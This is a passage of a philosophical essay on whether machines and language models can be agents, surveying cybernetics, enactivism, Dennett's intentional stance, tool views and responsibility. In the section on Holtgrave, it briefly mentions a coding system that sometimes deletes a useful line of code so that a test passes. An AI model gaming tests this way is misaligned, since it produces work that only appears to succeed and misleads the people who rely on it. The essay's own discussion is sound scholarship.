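The comparison with the brain shows only that a mechanical description isn't enough to rule out choice. It doesn't show that the coding system does choose, since storms, which don't choose, can also be described mechanically. Sartre wouldn't count the comparison in the machine's favour either, because he thinks no description of states, in neurons or silicon, would ever reveal a desire.

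Some discoveries about a mechanism would count against choice. If engineers found that the system deleted a line whenever the clock showed an even number of seconds, whatever the tests reported, we should stop saying that it chose the line, just as we stop saying that Davidson's climber let go of the rope once we learn that nervousness loosened his grip. In the billing case, the system's edits did depend on the test results. The softmax formula would be the same whether or not they did, because that dependence lies in how the inputs 2, 1 and 0 were produced.

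## The view that agency begins with a living body's needs

Some philosophers and biologists think that agency begins with bodies that have to act to go on existing, so "appetite" in this section means need. On this view, a machine is not an agent because it would be no worse off if it did nothing. Sartre, by contrast, thought that a dehydrated body no more wants water than brine does.

### The torpedo and the mouse

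The dispute goes back to a short paper from the Second World War, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which defined purpose in a way that fits both a torpedo and a cat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote it with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of this work and became central to cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems.

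"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the behaving thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's movement is orderly, but it has no purpose because it isn't directed at a final state, even though the clock's maker had a purpose. Someone may aim a gun, but hitting a target is no part of how a gun works. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does behave purposefully, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that the gap between where a thing is and where it should be controls what it does next.

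Suppose a simplified torpedo points 10 degrees to the left of its target, and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each correction is *k* times the error, the next error is (1 − *k*) times the last one. With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo swings 15 degrees to the right of the target, then 22.5 degrees to the left, and soon misses altogether. Rosenblueth and his co-authors recognised these growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The resemblance is good evidence that the same analysis of control applies to both machines and animals.

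It is weaker evidence that the torpedo has a purpose in the sense that the patient does. The 1943 method covers only a thing's inputs and outputs, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left out its internal organisation. They admit that studying the inside would reveal deep differences between organisms and machines, but the ones they list concern materials and energy, such as organisms being made mainly of colloids and machines mainly of metal.

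The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas disagreed with them in a 1953 essay, later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that the torpedo carries out a purpose without having one. His reason was that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism exists only by staying active. A torpedo left in a warehouse for ten years is still a torpedo, but a mouse that stops breathing soon dies. Jonas concluded that only the organism has a stake in what it does.

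Bacterial spores can lie dormant for decades with almost no detectable metabolism and then germinate, so Jonas's contrast doesn't hold for every organism at all times. This is only a minor problem for his view, since nobody would say that a dormant spore is acting. A candle flame is a harder case. It exists only as long as it burns, and its heat melts the wax that keeps it burning, yet it isn't an agent. Needing constant activity to exist is therefore not enough for agency, and Jonas's successors had to explain what a living cell does that a flame does not.

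### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a bacterium, enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) help to build the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and the reactions needed to repair it stop. A car factory also contains many processes that depend on one another, but it is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and has to be built by someone else.

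From 2005 onwards, Ezequiel Di Paolo developed the theory by asking how a cell manages its exchanges with the outside. A cell needs fresh matter and energy to rebuild itself, so if it were sealed it would starve and its waste would build up. But if it were completely open, its contents would disperse and it would no longer be a distinct thing. It therefore has to regulate what crosses its membrane, for instance by pumping out ions that have leaked in.

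Di Paolo also saw that self-production alone sets an all-or-nothing standard, since a cell either keeps producing itself or dies. A tough cell might survive a rise in salt without responding to it. An adaptive cell detects that it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and acts before reaching it. These ideas grew into enactivism, which holds that minds arise from the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) think the label "autopoietic enactivism" may be misleading, because the later work extends the original theory and perhaps departs from it.

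Enactivists claim that this organisation makes things good or bad for the cell itself. Sugar in a pond is only a chemical until a bacterium lives on it. Then the sugar is food, and a substance that breaks up the bacterium's membrane is poison. The poison is bad for the bacterium even if a doctor is glad that it works. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

However, the fact that a cell will fall apart without sugar does not by itself show that sugar is good for the cell. An ice cube will melt outside a freezer, but we don't say that the freezer is good for it. An enactivist can answer that the ice cube does nothing to stay cold, while the cell's processes are organised to keep themselves going and can fail to do so. This explains why the cell does what it does, but it doesn't fully explain why keeping going should count as success for the cell and not merely as what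 cells tend to do. Barrett raises a similar doubt, asking whether the enactive account brings real purposes back into biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have them.

Even so, enactivists have found a standard that comes from how the cell works, not from anyone's interests. The torpedo has no such standard. Apart from the navy's aims, hitting the ship is no better than missing it, and by the standard of self-preservation it is worse, because the torpedo is destroyed.

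### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from a description they expect most people to accept: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from this description and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

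The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a bottle fails because the bottle sets the boundary. A robot has a casing that holds its parts together and a designer who regards them as one device, but on this view neither gives it an identity of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues support the condition with a regress. If an agent's identity depended on an observer, then the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. But this proves only that some agents must have an identity of their own, and leaves open whether people, who do have one, could pick out a robot as a further agent.

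Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be the source of the interaction. A kitten gets warmer when its mother lies down beside it, which is just what the kitten needs, but the mother is the one acting. One might think that the source is whatever supplies the energy, and the 1943 paper does classify a soaring bird as passive because the wind carries it. Barandiaran and colleagues disagree, since the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. They propose that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. Writing *S* for the state of the agent and *E* for the state of the environment, they begin with

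dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E).

Each changes in a way that depends on both, so these equations treat the two sides alike. Both also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for a limited time:

Δp = H(S).

Here *p* stands for the background conditions that the agent itself can alter. A diver alters them when she pushes off a cliff with her legs, and gravity then pulls her down. A walker who slips on a loose stone at the same spot falls in almost the same way, but he did not cause the change in his footing.

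The normativity condition is that the system must regulate the interaction by a norm of its own. A norm is something one can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find food. The law of gravity isn't a norm in this sense, because planets can't fail to obey it. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from her own body, but it isn't an action, because it isn't regulated by anything she is trying to do.

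The table shows how four systems fare.

| System | Marks itself off from its surroundings? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes, it builds its own membrane | Yes | Yes, keeping its metabolism going |
| Thermostat | No | Barely, it switches the boiler | No, the householder sets it |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, it has a casing that others made | Largely | No, though recharging raises a doubt |
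| Language model | No | Partly, and more so when it runs in a loop with tools | No, its training and its prompts come from outside |

*E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tumbles less often, so it spends more time swimming towards the source. But in 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise, so its swimming can depend on what its receptors detect rather than on what it needs. This is presumably why Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They could also treat Adler's bacteria as mistaken agents, much like a person who enjoys saccharin.

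The vacuum cleaner comes closer than one might expect to meeting the full 2009 definition, which requires a network in which each process depends on another, supports another, and would run down alone. The system must also deal with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The vacuum's charge powers its program, the program steers it to the dock, and the dock restores the charge, which fits the wording quite well. However, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem amounts to an outside constraint if it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole. A recharging threshold of 15 per cent is such a norm, but so, more or less, is a receptor that sends a cell after useless chemicals.

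A better distinction is what the recharging maintains. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated three things that people might mean by metabolism when they ask whether artificial creatures could be alive. A system may simply depend on energy, it may store and budget its own supply, or it may use energy to build and maintain its own body. The vacuum manages its supply, but recharging does not replace a worn brush. It also stays intact when its battery is flat, whereas a bacterium that goes without energy for long enough disintegrates.

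### The library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same three conditions to language models. They acknowledge that the result depends on the theory one starts from. A language model can comfortably count as an agent, they say, if a mind is essentially something that draws inferences from representations of the world, but it cannot on the enactive account.

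Barandiaran and Almendros begin their argument about individuality with the difficulty of saying whether the system is the text being processed, the network that processes it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. None of these produces or repairs itself by generating text. As for norms, engineers chose the error that the network learns to reduce, and the network's survival does not depend on it. The model comes somewhat closer to being a source of interaction. By itself it only responds to a prompt, but a loop with memory and tools lets it write text that changes what it will do next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard still acts, so relying on external memory can't be what disqualifies a machine from being an agent.

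Some of their evidence is less convincing. The coding system in the billing example undid its first change after two tests failed, without being told to, which counts against their claim that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it. They could reply that the test results act as a prompt, but then a cook who tastes the soup and adds salt is also responding to a prompt. Their claim that a model's activity doesn't directly affect it is true of a finished model whose numbers no longer change, but in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts determine how an algorithm adjusts those numbers.

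The individuality condition still holds despite these objections. The numbers that make up the model are equally safe on the company's servers whether the coding system's edits succeed or fail. A company might delete an unpopular model, just as a publisher might pulp an unpopular novel, but we don't conclude that the novel needs readers the way a dog needs food.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they think we need a better word for them than "tool". They distinguish an operation, which someone can interpret from outside as leading to an end, from an action, which the agent defines from within, and they use "task" to cover both. When the coding system deletes a line, it performs a task by carrying out an operation, whereas the programmer would have performed the same task through an action. They call the language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks".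 It is an automaton because it runs without supervision but cannot set its own norms. Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because it learned from the writings of people who had purposes. They add that when a person works with such a system, it can help form the person's intention in a way that no earlier instrument did.

Boden argued more bluntly in *Robot Says: Whatever*, a 2018 essay in *Aeon*, that caring about anything depends on having needs, and that computers have none, so nothing matters to them, however clever they become. This explains why people find it odd to offer a chess program a prize. Her argument requires only that nothing can care unless it has needs. Needs don't guarantee caring, since a tomato plant needs water and presumably doesn't care about it. To test her claim, we have to look at agents whose aims have little to do with their bodies.

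### Hunger strikers, immortals and bacteria

Bobby Sands died in a Northern Irish prison in 1981 after 66 days on hunger strike. He was plainly an agent, and he acted against his most basic need. If all of an agent's norms came from its metabolism, his fast would have to be a malfunction, like a tremor.

Enactivists reply that norms begin with metabolism but are not limited to it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that asserts its own identity through action. A habit sustains itself somewhat as a cell does, because each repetition strengthens the tendency to repeat. A network of habits can amount to an identity, such as being a philosopher, which brings norms that no bacterium has. Their example is the struggle to write a good paper about GPT. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces the development from self-maintaining protocells to human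 autonomy. On this account, Sands had become someone for whom giving in would have been a kind of failure, and he acted by that norm.

This is a good answer to most cases of self-sacrifice, including the student who skips meals to finish an essay. It only partly covers Sands, because his fast destroyed his identity along with his body. Under the 2009 definition, an agent's adaptive behaviour helps to maintain some of the processes that constitute it, and a fatal fast does not. If the fast qualifies because it helped to maintain his political movement, then the movement seems to be the agent. Defenders of the view would do better to concede that self-maintenance explains how beings with norms came to exist, and that such beings can then follow their norms even when doing so destroys them.

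An imagined case challenges the view further. Suppose an immortal being never eats, cannot be injured, and would continue to exist even if it did nothing. It watches two villages quarrel over a well. After weighing whether to send rain or leave them to negotiate, it sends rain because it wants the quarrel to end. This is an action by both Davidson's standard and Anscombe's. The being has no bodily needs, but it seems to care what happens to the villagers.

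Barandiaran and colleagues can accept the case up to a point, because they hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that other kinds of self-sustaining process might also ground it. The immortal's concern for the villages might be one of these, if it has to keep renewing that concern or lose it. But we can stipulate that the concern never fades. An enactivist could then say that we have described something impossible, and that a being with nothing at stake would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. But the things a being cares about can be at stake even when its own existence is not. A parent who worries about a child's exam is not worried about ceasing to exist. So need doesn't seem to be part of what agency means, though agency may only ever have arisen from need. This also weakens Boden's argument. If a being without needs could care, a computer's lack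 of needs doesn't prove that nothing matters to it, although it does remove the usual explanation of how anything comes to matter.

Other critics think the account sets the bar too low. If *E. coli* is an agent, the word may seem to have lost its connection with choosing and having reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that they are defining only minimal agency, and that they don't count everything an organism undergoes as action. When water passes through a cell's membrane by osmosis, the cell may benefit, but it has not acted. They also stress that a bacterium's world contains very little. The bacterium registers that a concentration is rising or falling over time, but nothing in it represents that it has moved. Honeybees, which may find their way home by matching a sequence of remembered views, have a richer world, and people, who can think about distant places and future years, have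 a far richer one.

This is a fair reply as long as nobody takes the bacterium's agency as proof that it deliberates. However, it implies that a person contains billions of agents, since a white blood cell also builds its own membrane and pursues invading bacteria. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that self-maintaining systems can lie inside one another, from metabolism and the immune system up to social life. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks a more basic question about their conditions: whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. If we only ascribe it, needing food doesn't automatically give a bacterium a better claim to agency than a thermostat has. We would have to ask what describing either of them as an agent helps us explain.

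## The view that machines carry out only human purposes

Many people think a machine's goals always belong to somebody else, whatever they believe about consciousness or metabolism. On this view, a torpedo wants nothing itself and only serves the navy's goal of hitting the ship. In this section, "appetite" therefore means a goal of one's own.

A goal can be borrowed in the sense that it came from someone else, that its holder cannot revise it, or that its holder does not endorse it. Each of these can be true without the others, though writers on machines often treat them as one claim. A nurse who got her vocation from her mother may endorse it and be able to give it up. A father may be unable to stop caring about his children, though nobody told him to care and he is glad that he does. A man may disapprove of his aim of outdoing his brother, even if he thought of it himself and could drop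 it.

### Maps, abacuses and language models

In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul suggested that language models have "instrumental knowledge", shown by their success at predicting text across many tasks, and that models might build knowledge of the world from it. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply from the same year, object that this treats a tool as if it were an agent. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The destinations to reach and the debts to pay belong to the people who use them. They argue that a language model is the same kind of tool, one that performs only our tasks and whose answers are true or relevant only by our standards.

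A map is an easy case because it does nothing by itself. A satnav works out a new route when the driver misses a turn, but it has no more need to get home than the map has, so the amount of processing inside a device doesn't matter. However, an accountant also adds up debts that she doesn't owe. Her client sets the task and decides whether the result is useful, but she is still an agent. She presumably differs from an abacus because she has her own reasons for doing the work, such as her fee or her pride in getting it right. Goddu and colleagues therefore also need to claim that a model isn't committed to any of the tasks we give it, which is a claim about endorsement.

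Their argument for it is that a model of something does not become the thing it models. This is true of a weather simulation, which doesn't make anything wet. But a model aeroplane can fly, and a computer that simulates an abacus really does add. People who think language models are agents believe that pursuing a goal is more like flying or adding than like raining, and the letter doesn't show that this belief is wrong.

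Goddu and colleagues have a better argument about causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict that green will follow red without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, or that the colours would stop if it broke. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of such prediction yields the idea of making something happen. They think that children get this idea from their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

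This is a reasonable doubt about a model that has only ever predicted text, although that text includes many reports of what happened when someone unplugged something. It applies less well to the coding system, which undid its first change after the tests showed what it had broken. Goddu and colleagues say that instrumental knowledge, properly understood, comes from noticing how outcomes depend on one's actions. They could answer that the system did not need or want the tests to pass. But then the argument about causes would depend on the claim that the system has no goals of its own, so it could not also be evidence for that claim.

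### Resisting the piano

The letter ends by suggesting that language models don't really do anything. Noë argues for this more fully in *Rage against the machine*, an essay in *Aeon*. He says that computers don't write or play, or even compute. In his view, any intelligence associated with a pencil or a calculator belongs to the people who invented it and use it.

Noë traces the opposite impression to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine takes a person's place in a typed conversation. Typing removes the breath and movement of speech. Treating conversation as a game with settled rules and a fixed way of winning leaves out how people argue about rules while they follow them. Noë's main example is the piano. A pianist has to adapt her posture and hands to the keys, but she also struggles with the instrument and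 pushes back, and he thinks the music comes out of that struggle. Speakers likewise question each other's words and change the language by doing so. He says computers have no concerns of their own and only make moves in our games, without creating new games.

Noë claims both that computers cannot revise the norms they work under and that nothing matters to them. What he says about new games is false if taken literally. In 2007 Ludi, a program written by Cameron Browne, devised a board game called Yavalath, which a publisher later sold. Noë could reply that Browne decided what would count as a good game and that Ludi did not care whether anyone ever played it. That is probably right, but it means that inventing a game is not a good test of either claim.

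Revising norms is also a poor test of agency in general. A spider responds when something disturbs its web, but it doesn't question how webs should be built. Either an agent need not be able to revise its norms, or spiders aren't agents and Noë's standard excludes far more than computers. He would do better to rely on his claim that nothing bothers a computer. In making that claim he quotes Jonas, who saw irritability as the germ of having a world, so this part of his case depends on the view that agency begins with a living body's needs.

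If computers do nothing, someone else must have deleted the line of billing code. Noë can say that the programmer deleted it by using the system, just as Davidson's man alerted a prowler by flipping a light switch. This is less strange than it sounds, since people do many things unintentionally with tools. But unlike a light switch, the system tried two other edits first. If only the programmer did anything, then he also made and undid those edits, even though he knew nothing about them.

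### The painter's robot and the shepherd's dog

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), Holtgrave accepts that we can describe AI as an agent but asks what we gain by doing so when a human agent is also involved. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. It draws single lines well but ruins whole pictures. The painter learns how to word his commands and what to expect from them, until using the robot is no different for him from using a brush. A bystander insists that the robot made the painting. Holtgrave thinks the bystander sees a second agent only because he lacks the painter's practical knowledge. Likewise, someone who burns her hair with a toaster explains nothing by appealing to the toaster's agency.

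He answers two obvious objections. The first is that nobody fully understands what happens inside a large neural network. He replies that a photographer can master a camera without knowing the physics. The second is that a language model may give different outputs for the same input. He replies that an artist who throws dice to choose a colour intends to leave the result to chance, which does not make the dice a second artist.

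Holtgrave doesn't need any of the three claims about borrowed goals, because his argument is about explanation. He thinks that once the user knows what she is doing, mentioning another agent adds nothing. A shepherd and her dog are a problem for this argument. When a novice whistles, the dog may run the wrong way. An expert can send it almost exactly where she wants, but the dog is still an agent, and part of her skill is knowing what it is after and what will distract it. Skill with a coding system may be similar. An experienced programmer reads every change because he knows that the system will sometimes delete a useful line to get a test to pass, and in saying so he describes the system in terms of a goal. Holtgrave regards such descriptions, which Dennett's intentional stance permits, as typically a sign of ignorance, but this one is part of the programmer's expertise.

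He also uses Martin Heidegger's account of tools. For Heidegger, a hammer is a tool because it belongs with other things that people use, not because of its shape or what happens inside it. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, boards are for making walls, and walls keep out the weather. If builders printed their houses and stopped using nails, the hammer would no longer be a tool in that setting. So complicated processes inside a language model don't show that it isn't a tool. But if being a tool depends only on how people use something, we can't infer what a thing is like inside from the fact that it is a tool, and it might also be an agent.

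Holtgrave admits that a labourer on a building site may be both. He tries to limit this concession by saying that if the building fails, the employer's lack of practical knowledge would not plausibly explain the failure. Yet a foreman who doesn't know how to instruct bricklayers may well end up with a crooked wall, and his ignorance would explain it, although the bricklayers would still have laid the bricks.

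### Living tools

Aristotle also called some people tools. In the *Politics*, he says that a helmsman's rudder is a lifeless tool and his lookout a living one, and he classes the slave as a living tool. He adds that masters would not need slaves if tools could work by themselves, as a shuttle would if it wove unaided. He also claimed, falsely, that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate. But he allowed, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that a master can be friends with a slave as a human being, though not as a slave.

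Suppose the lookout is enslaved. The helmsman gave him the task of watching for rocks, he isn't free to change it, and he may hate the voyage. His goal is borrowed in all three ways, but he still acts when he sees a rock and shouts a warning. A person used as an instrument is wronged, but he is still an agent.

A defender of the tool view can reasonably answer that the lookout shouts because he wants to avoid drowning or a beating, and nobody gave him that want. He adopts the helmsman's goal because it serves goals he already had. On this view, a machine's goals are all borrowed, including those that lead it to adopt others. To test that claim, we need a machine that does a great deal on its own initiative but gets all its goals from its designer.

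### The sleeper and the genes

Dennett describes such a machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to survive until then is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Your grandchildren will be dead long before that, so you cannot count on anyone to look after you. A building with its own supply of water and sunlight could not move if someone decided to put a freeway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. You will be asleep and unable to guide the robot, so it has to find fuel, recognise danger and make plans that you never thought of. Over four centuries it will have to set itself new goals, which might include guarding a reservoir for thirty years.

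Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, would say that guarding the reservoir is only a sub-goal. She grants that some AI systems have minimal agency, but holds that people set the goals that the systems' sub-goals serve. Her example is a program that monitors its users' mental health. When the evidence is unclear, it overestimates the risk that a user will self-harm. This makes sense only if we know that the designers wanted people to seek help. Popa takes her definition of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, who exclude machines because they require an agent's norm to be its own. She leaves out that requirement, so her definition can include some AI systems.

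Of the three claims, Popa needs only the one about origin, and this is the claim Dennett's comparison targets. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he repeats his suggestion that we are, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, survival machines for our genes, and says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed it as too radical. Genes cannot look for food or run from a fire, but bodies can, and the genes that built successful bodies are the ones that survived. We are therefore related to our genes as the robot is to the sleeper. If the robot's goals are borrowed because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then our goals are borrowed from our genes for the same reason.

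Dennett accepts that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, and he thinks they are no less real for that. One could also conclude that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is. People who use contraception want sex without offspring, although their ancestors evolved to want sex because it produced offspring. The desire is their own, and they pursue it in a way that doesn't help spread their genes.

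Another of Dennett's examples is a machine whose purpose is entirely borrowed. An American vending machine accepts quarters and is supposed to reject everything else. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and size. There, accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake. The machine's purpose has changed, though nothing inside it has, because that purpose existed only in the minds of its users. The survival robot, by contrast, would still walk off to look for fuel if a museum bought it as a sculpture. Its goal came from the sleeper but no longer depends on what anyone thinks the robot is for. The coding system is somewhere in between, because a new request gives it a new task but leaves in place whatever tendencies its training produced.

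### Evolution intends nothing

One could reply to Dennett's comparison that the sleeper wanted something and our genes did not. Popa draws this contrast too. A bird's wing looks designed for flying, but biologists can explain it without mentioning a designer. She points out that people literally do design AI systems. So the robot, unlike us, got its goals from somebody.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, agrees that natural selection has no plan, but does not think this difference alone defeats Dennett. Dennett's comparison works only if natural selection explains human minds in the way that a programmer's design explains a program. Nanay doubts that it does, partly because of an argument by Elliott Sober. Suppose a mouse has two young, and a mutation gives the female a useful trait. Her brother lacks the trait and dies. Her daughter later inherits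 the trait, and would have done so even if the brother had lived. The daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, while selection only removed the brother. Karen Neander replies that selection helps to explain traits when its effects build up over many generations. Nanay leaves that dispute open and concludes that Dennett relies on a controversial claim in the philosophy of biology.

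Even if the comparison with evolution fails, it isn't clear that having a designer is what deprives a machine of its own goals. If lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a robot exactly like the sleeper's, with a capsule inside, the robot would guard the capsule and look for fuel in the same way, though nobody intended it to. If the designed robot has no goals of its own, it would be odd for this one to have some merely because nobody designed it. Popa could say that the accidental robot has no goals at all. But organisms had no designer either, so something else must give them goals, perhaps their metabolism or their history of selection, and that would be what separates them from machines.

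Another person's intention does sometimes seem to affect whether a desire is one's own. If a hypnotist makes a vegetarian crave steak, we would hesitate to call the craving hers. But the trouble is mainly that she doesn't endorse the craving, because it conflicts with values she already had. It would conflict with them just as much if she had woken up with it after a fever. A newly built robot has no earlier values for its designer to override, so we can learn little from her case about whether the robot's goals are its own.

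### Who answers for the machine

Popa's main concern is responsibility. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Their behaviour comes to depend more on their surroundings than on their original programming, so their programmers cannot fully foresee or control it, and it seems unfair to blame them. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we leave out human goals. She discusses a robot toy that learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. Running around may serve the designers' goal of entertaining the child, but it violates a safety norm that they should have considered when designing and testing the toy. We can see this without following the robot's calculations. She would assign responsibility widely, including to the institutions that approve such products.

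This is a sensible way to treat the toy, but the source of its goal doesn't explain why the designers are responsible. A contract killer gets his goal from a client and is still guilty of murder. A dog that bites a postman has a goal that nobody gave it, yet its owner may have to answer for the bite. Responsibility depends on whether the one who did the harm can answer for it, and whether somebody else could and should have prevented it. The toy can't answer for anything, and its designers should have expected a collision. Keshet also leaves responsibility with people, but on the ground that a model cannot take its outputs as its own. Popa agrees with Matthias that we should not blame people for what they could not fully control. So there may still be accidents for which nobody is to blame, even if the maker ought to pay for the damage.

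Some social scientists think questions about responsibility come first. In the 2025 conference paper *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people grant or refuse in their dealings with one another, not something an individual system has in degrees, and that it cannot be separated from holding someone to account. They use a scheme from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act. They apply the scheme to six definitions of artificial agents from the 1990s. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any form of accountability, since he expects an agent to return a favour.

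Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their products are agents, because blame may then shift from the company to an opaque neural network. A similar issue arose in a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the suggestion.

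The warning is sound, but the theory behind it has difficulty accounting for enslaved people, whom Aristotle called living tools. In the American South, slave codes treated enslaved people as property but also punished them for crimes. Slaveholders treated them as agents when that allowed punishment, but not when it would have brought rights. Timaite and Castelle can explain this well, since they expect people to assign agency in ways that suit them. But enslaved people planned and acted whatever status the law gave them. If agency were only a status, the slaveholders could not have been mistaken about it. The social view is therefore more convincing as an account of how people assign blame than of what an agent is.

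One can also keep the blame with companies without denying that their products are agents. An airline is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers at the check-in desk, and nobody doubts that the staff are agents.

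## The view that whatever is best explained by its goals is an agent

Chess commentators often say a program wants to trade queens or win a weak pawn. Some philosophers think such remarks can be literally true. On their view, a system is an agent if its goals explain what it does better than anything else would. "Appetite" here means functional desire, so a machine could have an appetite without feeling hungry, having a body to feed or choosing its own goals.

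### Three ways to predict a chess program

The view comes largely from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose a pawn is attacking a chess program's queen, and we want to know the program's next move.

From the physical stance, we would measure the voltages in the computer's circuits and use the laws of physics to predict what it will do. This would work even if a circuit had cracked, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, we ignore the circuits, assume that the program works as intended, and follow its instructions ourselves. The program might count a queen as nine points and a pawn as one, look a few moves ahead, and choose the move that leads to the best total. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead for each side means checking 30⁴, or about 810,000, sequences. From the intentional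 stance, we assume only that the program knows the rules and the position and wants to win. A sensible player would move the queen to safety, so we predict at once that the program will too.

The quicker methods are also riskier. If the program has a bug and leaves its queen where it is, the intentional stance gives the wrong answer, and we have to go back to the code to find out why.

Dennett denied that everything we can describe this way has beliefs and desires. He joked that we could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there. This would explain why the lectern doesn't move, but we already knew it wouldn't. A single assumption about what the chess program wants, however, lets us make a new prediction for every position.

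### Evidence or definition

Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes this definition and worries that it makes agency depend on the observer. He keeps Dennett's method, but if a system's goals explain its behaviour well, he takes that as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains how things move, though gravity does not depend on their explanations.

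The difference matters for a program that only looks things up. Computers have worked out the result of every position in chess endings with up to seven pieces. Imagine a program whose memory holds one good move for each of these positions and nothing else. We can predict its play very well by supposing that it wants to win, so it seems to meet Dennett's definition. But it has no state that represents winning, and it never compares one outcome with another. On List's version, we can look inside the program and discover that its play misled us into thinking it was an agent. Dennett could point out that the stored moves must have come from somebody's search for winning moves. But that search is over, and the program that now plays doesn't contain it, so List's version is more plausible.

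List asks whether AI systems can have free will. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't.

An intentional agent acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like. A desire is a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, perhaps with a numerical value for each. A chess program might rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. If it also scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, it can weigh risks. An attack with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for a certain draw, so the program should prefer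 the draw.

Like Keshet, other critics object that language models only fit the statistics of their training data and give inconsistent answers. List replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and a model that keeps track of the world may predict text better. For instance, a model can better continue the record of a chess game if it represents where the pieces stand. Whether models contain such states is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have begun to look for beliefs and preferences in them.

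### Could it have done anything else?

To explain someone's behaviour by their goals, we have to assume that they had options. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter somehow compared the parties, picked one on that basis and could have chosen another. According to List, we make the same assumptions when we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

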